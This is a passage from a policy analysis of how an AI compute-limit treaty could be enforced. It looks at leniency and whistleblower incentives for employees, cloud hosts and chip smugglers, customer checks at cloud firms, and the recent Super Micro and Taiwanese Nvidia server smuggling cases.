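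Employees who might fill that gap have reason to hesitate. By early October, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Korbak said he lost his job over how he communicated with METR, the independent evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in, and that talking to METR was part of his work. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but staff at other companies may still conclude that contact with an approved evaluator is risky. A treaty would therefore have to define protected contact itself instead of leaving that to employers.

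Elon Musk's xAI faces a similar dispute. A former engineer sued in June, claiming that the company fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Sayidali and colleagues recall that in 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. None of these people was reporting a treaty breach, but someone who was would probably see similar risks in speaking up.

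### Is a company ever alone?

A breach by one company can still involve many people who might report it, particularly in a large training run. Baker and colleagues counted 85 "core contributors" to GPT-4, 222 to Llama 3 and 712 to Gemini. If each person had one chance in a thousand of reporting a secret run while it lasted, the chance of at least one report would be about 8 percent with 85 people and 51 percent with 712. In the reporting model's basic example, a 4.8 percent chance was enough to make silence a bad choice.

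But for a developer with a hundred times as much to win, the figure was 91 percent, which would require each of the 85 to have almost a 3 percent chance of talking. The objection also fails for small projects. If five researchers work on a forbidden algorithm and each has a one in a thousand chance of talking, the chance that at least one talks is about 0.5 percent. Where AI systems do the work instead of people, Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could require the systems to refuse forbidden work and report it. Someone would then have to remove that behavior before a breach, and that person would know about the breach.

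Employees are also less independent of one another than separate firms are. One employer controls their jobs, their access to records and often the lawyers they would consult. A company that exposes a partner can go on trading with others, but an engineer who exposes an employer may lose their career.

Two measures would make staff more useful as reporters. The first is personal immunity for those who took part in a breach, like the American program for individuals. It would reach the engineers whom the reward program excludes, and who may fear prosecution more than they want money. The second would help people who know something important without realizing it. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees read the parts of their employer's declarations that concern their own work, on a supervised computer whose screen is hidden from both the company's representative and the inspectors'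 representative. An engineer who reads that a cluster was used to serve customers in March, and remembers that it was not, can then tell the inspectors.

### When a company would confess

A company with no partners gains from immunity mainly when it already expects to be caught. A US Justice Department pilot program suggests how an employee's complaint could create that expectation. Under the program, a company that receives an internal complaint can usually avoid prosecution if it reports the matter itself as soon as reasonably practicable and within 120 days, and meets the other conditions. The company can still qualify if the employee has already gone to the department. Debevoise observes that the program encourages both the company and the employee to report promptly, because employees earn a reward only for information the department lacks.

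If a treaty copied this rule, a company could safely do nothing until somebody complained, and the 120 days allowed would be longer than a three-month training run. A better rule would set a limit of a few days and make an immediate halt to the run a condition of leniency. The company could finish its internal investigation afterward, as American cartel members do once they have reserved their place.

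Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could securely store declared programs and retest them when methods improve. A developer that passed this year's checks could still fail later ones, which might make it more likely to confess once it had little left to gain from the forbidden model.

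## Secret training on rented cloud computers

When a developer rents chips from a cloud firm (the host), the host bills the developer, repairs the machines and can cut off access at any time. The host is therefore well placed to report a secret training run. But leniency gives it a reason to report only if it knows about the run and has done something wrong. Many hosts would know very little, because cloud firms promise their customers privacy.

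### What a host can see

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) used privacy policies and conversations with cloud firms to work out what hosts record about their customers.

| Type of information | Examples | Does the host have it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | name, billing address, card details, internet addresses | yes | much of it |
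| Billing | type of hardware, hours of use | yes | hardly at all |
| Cluster measurements | power use, network traffic between machines | yes | partly, though the work would probably run slower |
| Chip measurements | how busy each chip and its memory are | some hosts | partly, at a similar cost |
| The work itself | code, data, training settings | no | does not apply |

Billing records show the maximum computation a customer can have done. An H100 would need about 281,000 hours at full rated speed to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, so a customer billed for fewer chip-hours than that cannot have passed the limit on that host's machines. At half speed, 1,000 H100s would reach the limit in a little over three weeks.

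Power use and network traffic give a host some idea of what kind of work a customer is running. Heim and colleagues think a host could probably tell large-scale training from answering users' requests. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody has systematically tested such methods on customers who try to disguise their work, and that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modeling.

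A host cannot see which model its customer is training without reading the customer's code or data. A host that measured a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP could not tell whether the customer was training a new model, which inspectors may have approved, or further training an old one, which the draft treaty bans at that size. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which uses secure hardware to prove facts about a job without revealing its contents, will eventually let hosts tell such cases apart, but it needs more development.

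### Deceived, incurious or complicit

A developer could rent 1,000 H100s and falsely tell the host it will use them to simulate proteins. If the host checks the developer's documents, finds them in order and believes the story, it will not know of any breach to confess.

Requiring cloud hosts to report large rentals to the treaty's inspectors, even when they suspect nothing, would help. Heim and colleagues point to precedents in other industries. Airlines keep records of passengers, banks have to keep records and act against illicit payments, and cloud firms already have legal duties to detect and report images of child sexual abuse. A bank that reports a suspicious payment generally may not tell the customer, and a treaty should copy that rule so that a developer has no warning before inspectors arrive.

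A host could also ask for proof that the inspectors had approved a run, since the draft treaty requires their approval above 10^22 FLOP. Heim and colleagues suggest that a host could require proof that a developer had notified its government before giving it access to enough chips for a large run. If the host had to confirm the approval with the inspectors, a forged letter would not be enough. The developer would have to pass the run off as other work or persuade the host to skip the check, in which case the host would have its own wrongdoing to confess in return for leniency.

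The host might instead suspect the truth and avoid asking. For example, an engineer might notice that the protein simulation draws power like a training run, and a sales manager might tell the engineer to leave a good customer alone. Lawyers call this willful blindness. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud firms report foreign customers' training of large AI models that could be used for malicious cyber activity, and the duty would have covered willful blindness as well as actual knowledge, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. Under a treaty with a similar standard, this host would face a penalty, so an offer of leniency could persuade it to confess.

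Willful blindness is difficult to prove because a host that was deceived and one that chose not to look have the same bills and power readings. The difference may appear only in a few internal messages. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) lists warning signs that hosts should investigate, such as use that does not fit the stated purpose, or a request for far more compute than leading models normally need. If a treaty required hosts to log each warning sign and their response, an unexplained gap in the log would be evidence against them, which would give their managers a reason to come forward.

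Penalizing hosts for knowing about secret training could also encourage them to know less. Only some hosts measure how busy each chip is, and those worried about liability might stop. The treaty would therefore have to specify the minimum that hosts must record.

In the remaining case, the host takes part in the breach. The cloud firm in the earlier example left the rented 10,000-chip cluster out of its declarations. Another host might enter a false customer name or certify a training run as something else. Such a host has the most to confess and the best evidence, since it can match the developer's payments to particular machines and hours.

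### Customer checks in 2026

The United States has no general rule that cloud firms must identify their customers. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud firms to verify the identity of foreign customers, according to the text on Justia (2024). Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* explains that the firms and their resellers would also have had to look into a customer's foreign owners, including anyone with at least 25 percent. But AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. According to legal notes reproduced by CustomsMobile, the proposal rested on two executive orders, and a later presidential order told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind actions under one of them that conflicted with the new administration's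 policy.

Export controls have introduced narrower checks. A US rule (Federal Register, 2026) covers companies that want their applications to sell Nvidia's H200 or similar chips to China considered case by case. They must certify that the buyer will screen remote users, and must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other places. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extends checks on customers' ownership to data centers abroad.

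These rules focus on the customer's identity and country because they are meant to keep computing power from rival states. An American developer that rented chips from an American host would pass every check, whatever it trained. Heim and colleagues recommend that hosts also record and verify domestic customers who use very large amounts of compute. A treaty between the United States and China would need at least this measure, since the companies most able to break it are in those two countries.

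Nvidia now asks smaller cloud firms for lists of their customers and each customer's needs before it allocates chips, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. Nvidia has not published the requirement and declined to comment. If the report is right, Nvidia, as well as the cloud firm, has a record of who planned to rent the chips. If inspectors could compare Nvidia's record with the cloud firm's declarations, they might find a customer who appears in only one.

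### One run across several hosts

A developer could divide a forbidden run among several accounts or hosts so that each part looks lawful. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, a paper for the AAAI conference on AI, examined whether regulators could still detect it. "Structuring" is a term from banking, where criminals break up a large payment into smaller ones that fall below the reporting limit. The paper's conclusion, that detection is probably feasible and practical, depends on five assumptions:

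- Fewer than ten cloud firms can host the training of a leading model.
- Each host records the hardware, duration, computing speed and network traffic of every large job.
- Hosts verify who their customers are.
- Hosts share reports of large jobs with each other or with a central regulator.
- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

In the method's first stage, each host checks whether a job exceeds thresholds for total operations, speed and traffic between machines. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, and one that exceeds at least one counts as possible training. In the second stage, the regulator adds up each customer's possible training jobs, including consecutive jobs and simultaneous ones that exchange a lot of data. If their combined operations or speed are too high, inspectors investigate the customer. For a legal limit of 10^26 operations, Seferis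 and Fist suggest a first-stage threshold of 10^24, so that the regulator also sees the smaller pieces of a divided run.

They argue that running the pieces one after another does not help the developer, because the regulator looks at their combined size and speed. Disguising a job can add activity but cannot remove the computing that training requires. They acknowledge one possible failure, which would come from future training methods whose separate parts hardly need to communicate. They recommend that governments follow that research closely and perhaps turn to checks built into the chips.

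The case is well reasoned, but Seferis and Fist did not test the method on real cloud records, and they note that the public datasets do not represent the training of leading models. The assumption about shared reports is furthest from current practice because it depends on governments that do not yet cooperate on this, although cloud firms could begin voluntarily. The method also requires hosts to know which accounts belong to the same customer, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes coordination between providers as the main difficulty in customer checks.

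Seferis and Fist consider limits of around 10^26 FLOP, and their method would be much harder to use under a stricter treaty. They would set the speed threshold low enough that anyone who stayed under it would need at least three years to train a forbidden model. For a limit of 10^24 FLOP, that speed is about eleven H100s. Inspectors would have to look into every customer who kept a dozen H100s busy, including many universities and small businesses. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because so few companies can afford to train a leading model, but that reasoning fails when the forbidden run costs a few million dollars.

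If a developer divides a run among three hosts and deceives them all, each sees an ordinary job and has nothing to confess, so only a regulator that adds up their reports can find the run. If all three knowingly take part, any of them could expose the developer, and each has two others to worry about, like the trading firms in the bought arrangement. A careful developer would therefore rather deceive several hosts than recruit them, so the duty to report matters more than leniency for catching divided runs.

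### How many possible hosts there are

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A day after publishing that estimate, Epoch AI (2026) corrected a double count of Oracle's chips equivalent to about a million H100s, or around 5 percent of the world total. If the estimate contained this error, the five firms' share would be closer to 75 percent.

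Some of these firms use many of their chips themselves, as Google and Meta do to train their own models. Heim and colleagues argue that rules for hosts should cover this internal use too, so that a company cannot escape them by claiming to have no customers.

How much this concentration helps inspectors depends on the treaty's limit. Reaching 10^27 FLOP in three months takes 260,000 H100s, more than one percent of the world's stock. Only a handful of companies could rent out that many, and inspectors could station staff at each of them. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, a developer could reach it in the same time with 260 H100s. The chips outside the five largest owners come to almost six million H100-equivalents, enough for more than 20,000 clusters of that size. Many of those chips are not for rent, but a developer would still have many small hosts to choose from.

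If inspectors concentrate on the largest cloud firms, violators will tend to go to smaller ones. A small cloud firm has fewer compliance staff and may need the business badly. CoreWeave, one of the best known, earned 62 percent of its 2024 revenue from a single customer, Microsoft. Rewarding a small host for coming forward also costs inspectors less.

### Why a host might stay quiet

If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, a run of 10^24 FLOP on chips working at half their peak speed would bring the host about $1.7 million. This is far too little to justify breaking a treaty for a firm like Amazon, so a large cloud firm that knowingly helped with a small forbidden run would probably have some motive other than the fee. A run of 10^27 FLOP would bring in about $1.7 billion, which could tempt any host.

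One such motive comes from owning part of the customer. Microsoft, OpenAI's longtime host, is also one of its largest investors. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of the company, then worth around $135 billion, and OpenAI had committed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. If news of a secret training run cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, Microsoft would lose about $13.5 billion on its shares, roughly ten times the fine that MAN avoided by confessing to the European truck cartel.

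Microsoft and OpenAI still count as two parties, because Microsoft's 27 percent stake in OpenAI does not give it control over whether OpenAI confesses. But the stake gives Microsoft less reason to accept an offer of immunity. Confessing would certainly reduce the value of its shares, a loss it only risks by staying silent, and immunity would cancel its penalty without making up for that loss.

The reporting model can show how much this matters. Let *L* be what the host loses on its stake if the breach comes to light, whoever reveals it. Reporting now costs *L*, and exposure by someone else costs *F* + *L*. Silence stops paying when the chance that another participant will report exceeds

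(*b* − *p*(*F* + *L*) + *L*) / (*b* − *p*(*F* + *L*) + *F* + *L*)

In the basic example, where the penalty is 100, this threshold is 4.8 percent for a host with no stake. It rises to 19 percent if the host would lose 20 on its stake, 50 percent if it would lose 100, and 91 percent if it would lose 1,000, the same as for the developer that expects an enormous profit. A host with a large investment in its customer should therefore still be counted among the parties that could report, but a designer should not expect distrust to make it report.

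Anthropic's position is similar, since its hosts, Amazon and Google, have both invested in it. Having two hosts helps a little, because each would have to consider what the other might do. OpenAI has also signed contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon since 2025, so a secret run would no longer necessarily be on Microsoft's computers.

Some hosts would gain from reporting. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all develop AI models of their own, and a penalty for a customer would remove a competitor. Some cartel members confess for the same reason, but this motive could also lead to false or exaggerated reports. Hosts should send their reports only to the treaty's inspectors, who can check the machines before anyone makes a public accusation.

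A treaty might also require a license to operate large AI clusters, and losing it could cost a cloud firm far more than any fine. If the penalty in the basic example rises from 100 to 1,000, a 5 percent chance of detection means an expected loss of 50, against a gain of 10. A host without a stake would then do better to report even if it trusted the developer completely, and most such hosts would never take part.

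Few governments would close a cloud company that hospitals and banks rely on, so the threat of closure is not very believable. A ban on hosting AI training, or on buying new chips, would hurt the company nearly as much and do less damage to its other customers. Immunity from that ban would then be worth a great deal to a large host.

Leniency would be worth less to a small host that relied on the violator for most of its income. The firm would lose its main customer if it reported the violation, and it might close even if it kept its license. The treaty organization could offer to take over the rest of the lease. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, this would cost at most about $1.7 million at the price assumed above, and it would keep the machines and their logs in place for inspectors.

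## AI chip smuggling networks

A developer that cannot rent enough computing power without attracting attention might secretly buy chips instead. No treaty forbids this yet, but the United States has required licenses for sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have evaded the rule on a large scale. Smuggling involves people and companies that are mostly independent of one another, so these cases are the closest real test of whether partners in a secret AI breach report each other.

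The test is imperfect because American law forbids the unlicensed sale, but a dealer in China can resell the chips legally. If both countries joined a treaty, both would have to punish the dealer.

### Who does what

The roles are clearest in two sets of criminal charges. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over another batch of Super Micro servers. The table is based on the prosecutors' accounts, most of which remain allegations.

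| Role | Task | Super Micro case | Taiwanese case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer on paper | orders the servers and claims it will use them | "Company-1" in Southeast Asia | Flying Tiger, a trading firm |
| Insiders at the makers | get the order past the sellers' checks | a co-founder and the manager of the Taiwan office | an Nvidia manager and Super Micro sales staff |
| Front company | hides where the servers go next | Company-1 | a company in Japan |
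| Broker | finds customers in China and arranges delivery | Willy Sun and others | Flying Tiger's head |
| Reseller | sells the servers on within China | not identified | not identified |
| End user | trains or runs AI models on them | not identified | not identified |

One party can fill several roles, so the table has fewer independent parties than cells. Prosecutors know least about the last two roles, but these matter most to a treaty's inspectors, who would want to find the chips.

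### The Super Micro case

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors allege that Wally Liaw, a co-founder and director of Super Micro, and Steven Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office, told executives of Company-1 to order servers as if for their own use. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025 and, with the help of Sun and other brokers, sent many of them to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there in about three weeks in the spring of 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the $2.5 billion worth of servers contained about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At the same price per H100-equivalent, the servers sent in those three weeks contained about 29,000, nearly three times as many as the cluster in the counting example.

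The network needed people inside Super Micro to get past the company's compliance team. As Company-1's orders grew, the team held up shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly had the holds lifted, and Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Super Micro's staff counted 2,107 servers in an August 2025 audit, but prosecutors say they were looking at replicas that did not work. The network allegedly prepared replicas again that December for inspectors from the US Commerce Department, which enforces export controls, and a surveillance camera recorded the preparations.

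AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October, including conspiracy to violate export controls. As of December 1, his plea agreement required him to give information and testimony if prosecutors asked, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while Chang remains at large in Taiwan. Super Micro is not a defendant, and its chief executive says the accused deceived the company.

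This network had about five independent parties by the seven-step count: Liaw, Chang, Sun, a second broker who allegedly helped prepare the replicas, and Company-1. If Chang was acting on Liaw's orders, there were four. The firm that repacked the servers in unmarked boxes could have done so without knowing why. An American offer of leniency would clearly have reached Liaw, who lives in California, and perhaps Company-1, whose business depended on American goods. The network therefore belongs in the "few" class, like Khan's, even though it moved $2.5 billion of equipment.

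### The Taiwanese case

Flying Tiger ordered 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips and declared that it would use them in Taiwan, but 74 went to China. Super Micro's Taiwanese subsidiary sells these servers only to approved buyers who promise not to pass them on to prohibited customers, and an order of eight or more triggers a site inspection, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*.

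*搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴* (王, 2026), a Central News Agency report, gives the fullest account of the indictment. Prosecutors say the defendants knew that the data center named in the order lacked the power and network capacity for 130 servers. A senior manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch allegedly emailed his superiors that he had completed the inspection and asked them to approve the sale. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), summarizing the Financial Times, calls the case the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports.

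A B300 server normally holds eight chips, so the 74 servers held nearly 600. Each chip is considerably faster than an H100, and 260 H100s would be enough to exceed the draft treaty's training limit in three months. So a network of fewer than ten people could supply enough chips for a forbidden training run.

According to the charge, a Super Micro sales manager named Wang hinted to a colleague, Lin, that he knew Lin's servers were going to China, and Lin gave him a share of the profits to keep him quiet. Unlike the unpaid chip dealer in the earlier example, Wang could make a believable threat to report without an offer of leniency, because he had not yet done anything wrong. If the charge is true, a colleague who might have exposed the network joined it instead.

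Prosecutors say the profit on the 74 servers was about $21 million, and the penalties are modest by comparison. *輝達員工涉AI晶片走私案 九人遭起訴凸顯管控挑戰* (何, 2026) reports that exporting the servers to China is not directly illegal under Taiwanese law. Prosecutors instead charged eight of the nine defendants with breach of trust and forgery, and asked for the maximum of five years for four of them, including the Nvidia manager.

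Prosecutors asked the court for leniency for two defendants who had confessed to everything and cooperated. One was the general manager of the distributor that had placed Flying Tiger's order, and the other was a businessman accused of siphoning money from that distributor with him. Both already faced charges, so the proposed leniency resembles the smaller reductions that competition authorities give to firms that confess after a raid.

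### How the cases came to light

The table shows what exposed four of the largest known breaches.

| Case | Alleged size | What exposed it | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion in servers | not stated; compliance staff and the Commerce Department had held shipments | one guilty plea, one denial, one defendant at large |
| Taiwan | 130 servers, 74 delivered | a drug investigation, then customs | nine people charged |
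| Singapore | $390 million in servers | an anonymous tip | three people charged with fraud |
| Huawei and TSMC | 2.9 million pieces of AI chip | an outside firm took apart a Huawei chip | TSMC may face a fine of $1 billion |

The Taiwanese case grew out of a coast guard drug investigation (SET News 三立新聞網, *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億*). Customs officers then stopped the last 56 servers, which the exporters had declared for Japan (Stan, *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*, 2026). Super Micro says its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of two former employees (AP, *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China*, 2026).

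*The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the Singapore and Huawei cases. In the Huawei case, front companies ordered chips from TSMC on behalf of Huawei, which US sanctions bar from buying them. TSMC says it alerted the US government, but by then outsiders had already found TSMC's work inside a Huawei chip.

No known participant in any of the four cases came forward before someone else had found evidence of the smuggling. The Singaporean tip is a possible exception, because the anonymous informant could have been a partner, an employee or a competitor. In the American case, Sun agreed to cooperate only after his arrest.

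This is evidence against expecting partners to report quickly, but it is weaker than it looks. Prosecutors often conceal informants, and they did not say what started the Super Micro investigation. Companies also disclose violations to the Commerce Department privately, so a breach that ended with an early confession might never be reported in the press. The numbers are also small. According to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), the Super Micro scheme began around October 2023, about 29 months before the indictment. If each of its five parties had been as likely to confess as the cartel members in Zhou's sample, at 5.5 percent a year, there would still have been about a 50 percent chance that none of them confessed in that time.

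Epoch AI notes a long gap between the Commerce Department's hold on shipments to Company-1 and the public charges. Super Micro's August audit came seven months before the indictment. A treaty's inspectors would have to act much faster once they suspected a breach, however they learned of it.

### How many chips got through

Criminal cases cover only detected smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's, enough for 66 clusters the size of the one in the counting example.

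The estimate combines two calculations. One starts with chips leaving legitimate channels. Epoch AI's researchers added up the public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which came from indictments and news investigations, and reached almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They discounted this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. They then divided the result by the share of smuggling that they think becomes public, for which their median is 25 percent. This gives a median of about 530,000.

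The other calculation starts with dealers inside China. The researchers estimated that there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. They multiplied these figures, added some chips for buyers who import without a dealer, and arrived at a median of about 700,000 chips.

The results agree fairly well, but both depend on rough inputs. Nobody has measured the detection rate. Epoch AI based its 25 percent figure partly on estimates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent), and allows a range of 10 to 80 percent. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, also make up almost 90 percent of the alleged total. According to journalists, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has fewer chips in its data centers than it imported. Hao Global accounts for only 1,776 H100s on the list, but that figure comes from a plea deal.

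*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), an earlier report from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI modeled its dealer calculation on the CNAS method, so the two estimates are not independent. Even Epoch AI's lowest estimate is enough chips for more than a thousand training runs at the draft treaty's limit.

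A detection rate of 25 percent would be high for the reporting model, whose basic example used 5 percent. At 25 percent, even a partner who trusts the others completely should confess once the penalty exceeds four times the gain. Few smugglers appear to have confessed, which suggests that they expected smaller penalties or thought they were unlikely to be caught. They may also have doubted that a confession would earn immunity. Epoch AI's rate also includes smuggling that only journalists uncovered, and a news story that doesn't name the seller does the seller no harm.

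Detection can also come too late to stop smuggled chips from being used. Epoch AI expects a fairly high detection rate partly because catching a repeat offender reveals earlier shipments, and by then those chips are already in use.

### Chips with no known owner

Once the chips reach a dealer in China, they can change hands without any official record. Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell restricted chips. CNAS counted 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, though sellers may well exaggerate.

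Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors under a treaty would be unable to trace about a million chips, and some of these chips would probably be among them. Many owners would have broken no law of their own country. Threatening to punish them for how they got the chips would encourage them to stay hidden, so a treaty should probably begin with an amnesty during which anyone can register chips without explaining where they came from. An owner would not need partners or evidence to use the amnesty. After the deadline, keeping a large unregistered stock would itself be a breach, and a dealer who sold to such an owner would have something to confess.

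Registration will work only if inspectors can identify the chips. The Super Micro case shows that labels and serial numbers on boxes are poor evidence when the people presenting them want to deceive. CNAS recommends software that lets owners prove a chip is not in a prohibited country, and a requirement to notify the government whenever a controlled chip is exported or changes owner. With a record of these notices, an inspector could ask the last registered owner where a missing chip went, which would give that owner a reason to name the buyer.

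### Why so few people confessed

Smuggling on this scale must involve hundreds of people, but most of those visible to reporters are dealers in China. Reselling the chips is legal there, so the sixth step of the count excludes these dealers. They are also fairly open about their business. CNAS found that most of the dealers journalists interviewed confirmed using several distributors and shell companies overseas. The dealers know who supplied them, so a payment might persuade them to reveal more.

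If China joined a treaty that banned unregistered sales, the same dealers would face a penalty and might fear one another's confessions. Dozens of people could then be frightened into reporting to inspectors. But the dealers would also stop advertising, so inspectors would lose the online listings that now make the trade easy to see.

Liaw, Chang and Sun, who took part from outside China, could each have received up to 30 years in prison on the original three counts. But according to CNAS, China's long history of smuggling American technology has rarely led to penalties. CNAS estimates that the smugglers in three reported cases probably made $140 million, while the Commerce Department's enforcement budget was about $55 million a year. A dealer in that market could reasonably expect never to be investigated.

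That expectation may be changing. Penalties for export violations are rising, but government-led training and outreach have slowed, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*. Heavier penalties make immunity more valuable, but a small dealer in Singapore will respond only if someone has told them about the offer.

### The leniency already on offer

Companies that break American export rules can already gain by confessing. Under the policy the Justice Department's National Security Division applied in 2024, a company that voluntarily disclosed a possible crime, cooperated fully and corrected the problem could normally expect to avoid prosecution and a fine, though it still had to give up its profits from the crime. A company could lose this treatment if senior managers were involved, which would have been a problem for Super Micro if the allegations against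 its co-founder are true.

The Commerce Department has a separate policy for civil fines. A company that discloses its own violation can roughly halve the starting point for its fine if it does so before the government has learned of the violation elsewhere and begun to investigate. In 2023 the department added that deliberately choosing not to disclose a significant violation would count against a company. It also said that if a company's report about someone else's violation led to enforcement, the report would count in its favor in any future case against that company. This last rule comes closest to the cartel program, because it rewards one firm for exposing another.

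The Justice Department applied its policy in the case of Sigma-Aldrich, an American supplier of laboratory chemicals. With help from one of the company's salespeople, a customer named Pen Yu obtained discounted biochemicals by posing as part of a university laboratory, then sent them to China with false export papers. The company told the Justice Department about the scheme a week after hiring outside lawyers, long before the lawyers finished investigating. In May 2024, the department announced that it would not prosecute the company. Yu and the salesperson pleaded guilty.

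This success involved a different kind of breach from a conspiracy between firms. The salesperson had deceived Sigma-Aldrich, which gained little from the fraud and lost little by exposing it. Super Micro says it is in a similar position, and it too has helped the authorities find former employees. In such cases the offer of leniency can work even though the company has no partner that might confess first.

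American export rules give deceived sellers a reason to come forward, because a company can owe a civil fine for an illegal export even if it did not know about it. A treaty that imposed similar liability on makers of chips and servers would give some of the largest and most closely watched companies in the trade a reason to report too. Honest suppliers are less likely to hide their mistakes when prompt disclosure reliably reduces the fine.

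Leniency offers are much weaker for a partner in the smuggling itself. They apply to companies, and an individual who confesses must rely on a prosecutor's judgment. Two companies can also both earn credit, so neither has a cartel member's urgent reason to confess first. A treaty could borrow the existing disclosure rules for deceived companies. For the people who arrange the sales, it could use cartel-style immunity, with a published guarantee for only the first to confess.

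### Paying informants

The US Stop Stealing our Chips Act would have the Commerce Department pay individuals who report export violations 10 to 30 percent of the fines it collects as a result. Senators Mark Warner and Mike Rounds introduced the bill in April 2025, and Warner's office announced in May 2026 that the Senate had passed it unanimously (*Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). The bill then still needed approval from the House of Representatives and the president, and it will lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends in January 2027.

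The text in the Congressional Record (2026) lets foreigners report violations, which matters because most violations happen abroad. An informant can report anonymously through a lawyer, and the department must decide within 60 days whether the report is credible. The department can give awards only for information it does not already have, so two people who know about the same shipment each have a reason to report first. But 60 days is two-thirds of a three-month training run, so a treaty would need a first decision within days.

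The awards could be large because the department can fine a violator up to twice the value of a transaction, according to IAPS. If the 74 servers in the Taiwanese case cost about $500,000 each, the largest possible fine would be $74 million and the award between $7 million and $22 million. The upper figure slightly exceeds the whole network's alleged profit, so it would probably have been worth more to Wang than his share, although he would have had to weigh it against losing his career.

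Awards come only from fines the department collects, and it may struggle to collect them. IAPS points out that many smugglers use small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. These resellers may have no American assets and could not pay a large fine anyway. An informant who exposes such a firm might get nothing, so the bill would work best against server makers and distributors with business in the United States. IAPS argues that funding awards only from collected fines also has an advantage, the one Spagnolo saw for cartels, since nobody can profit by staging a violation and then reporting it.

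The bill's larger gap is that it offers no immunity. It does not clearly deny awards to people who took part in a violation, but it bars awards for information the informant obtained by committing a crime, and a court might apply that to what a smuggler learned by smuggling. The Commerce Department must protect an informant's identity, but it may share the information with federal law enforcement, and prosecutors may use it before a grand jury. A broker such as Sun could report his partners, earn an award and still go to prison, much as the Tinners did after American agents paid them.

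Compliance staff face a different obstacle, because the bill generally bars awards to people who learn of a violation while auditing the company responsible or handling its internal legal problems. They can still qualify if 120 days pass after they raise the matter internally, or if they reasonably believe the company is obstructing an investigation. In the Super Micro case, the compliance team saw warning signs earlier than most, and the managers it was worried about allegedly lifted its holds. A treaty should let people in that position go to the inspectors immediately.

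An existing American program has similar limits. The Treasury Department's financial crimes office pays for reports of money laundering and sanctions violations, and the Commerce Department has encouraged people with information about illegal exports to use the program. IAPS notes that a fine from the Commerce Department alone does not qualify, so a tip about chips earns a reward only if it leads to action by the Treasury or the Justice Department.

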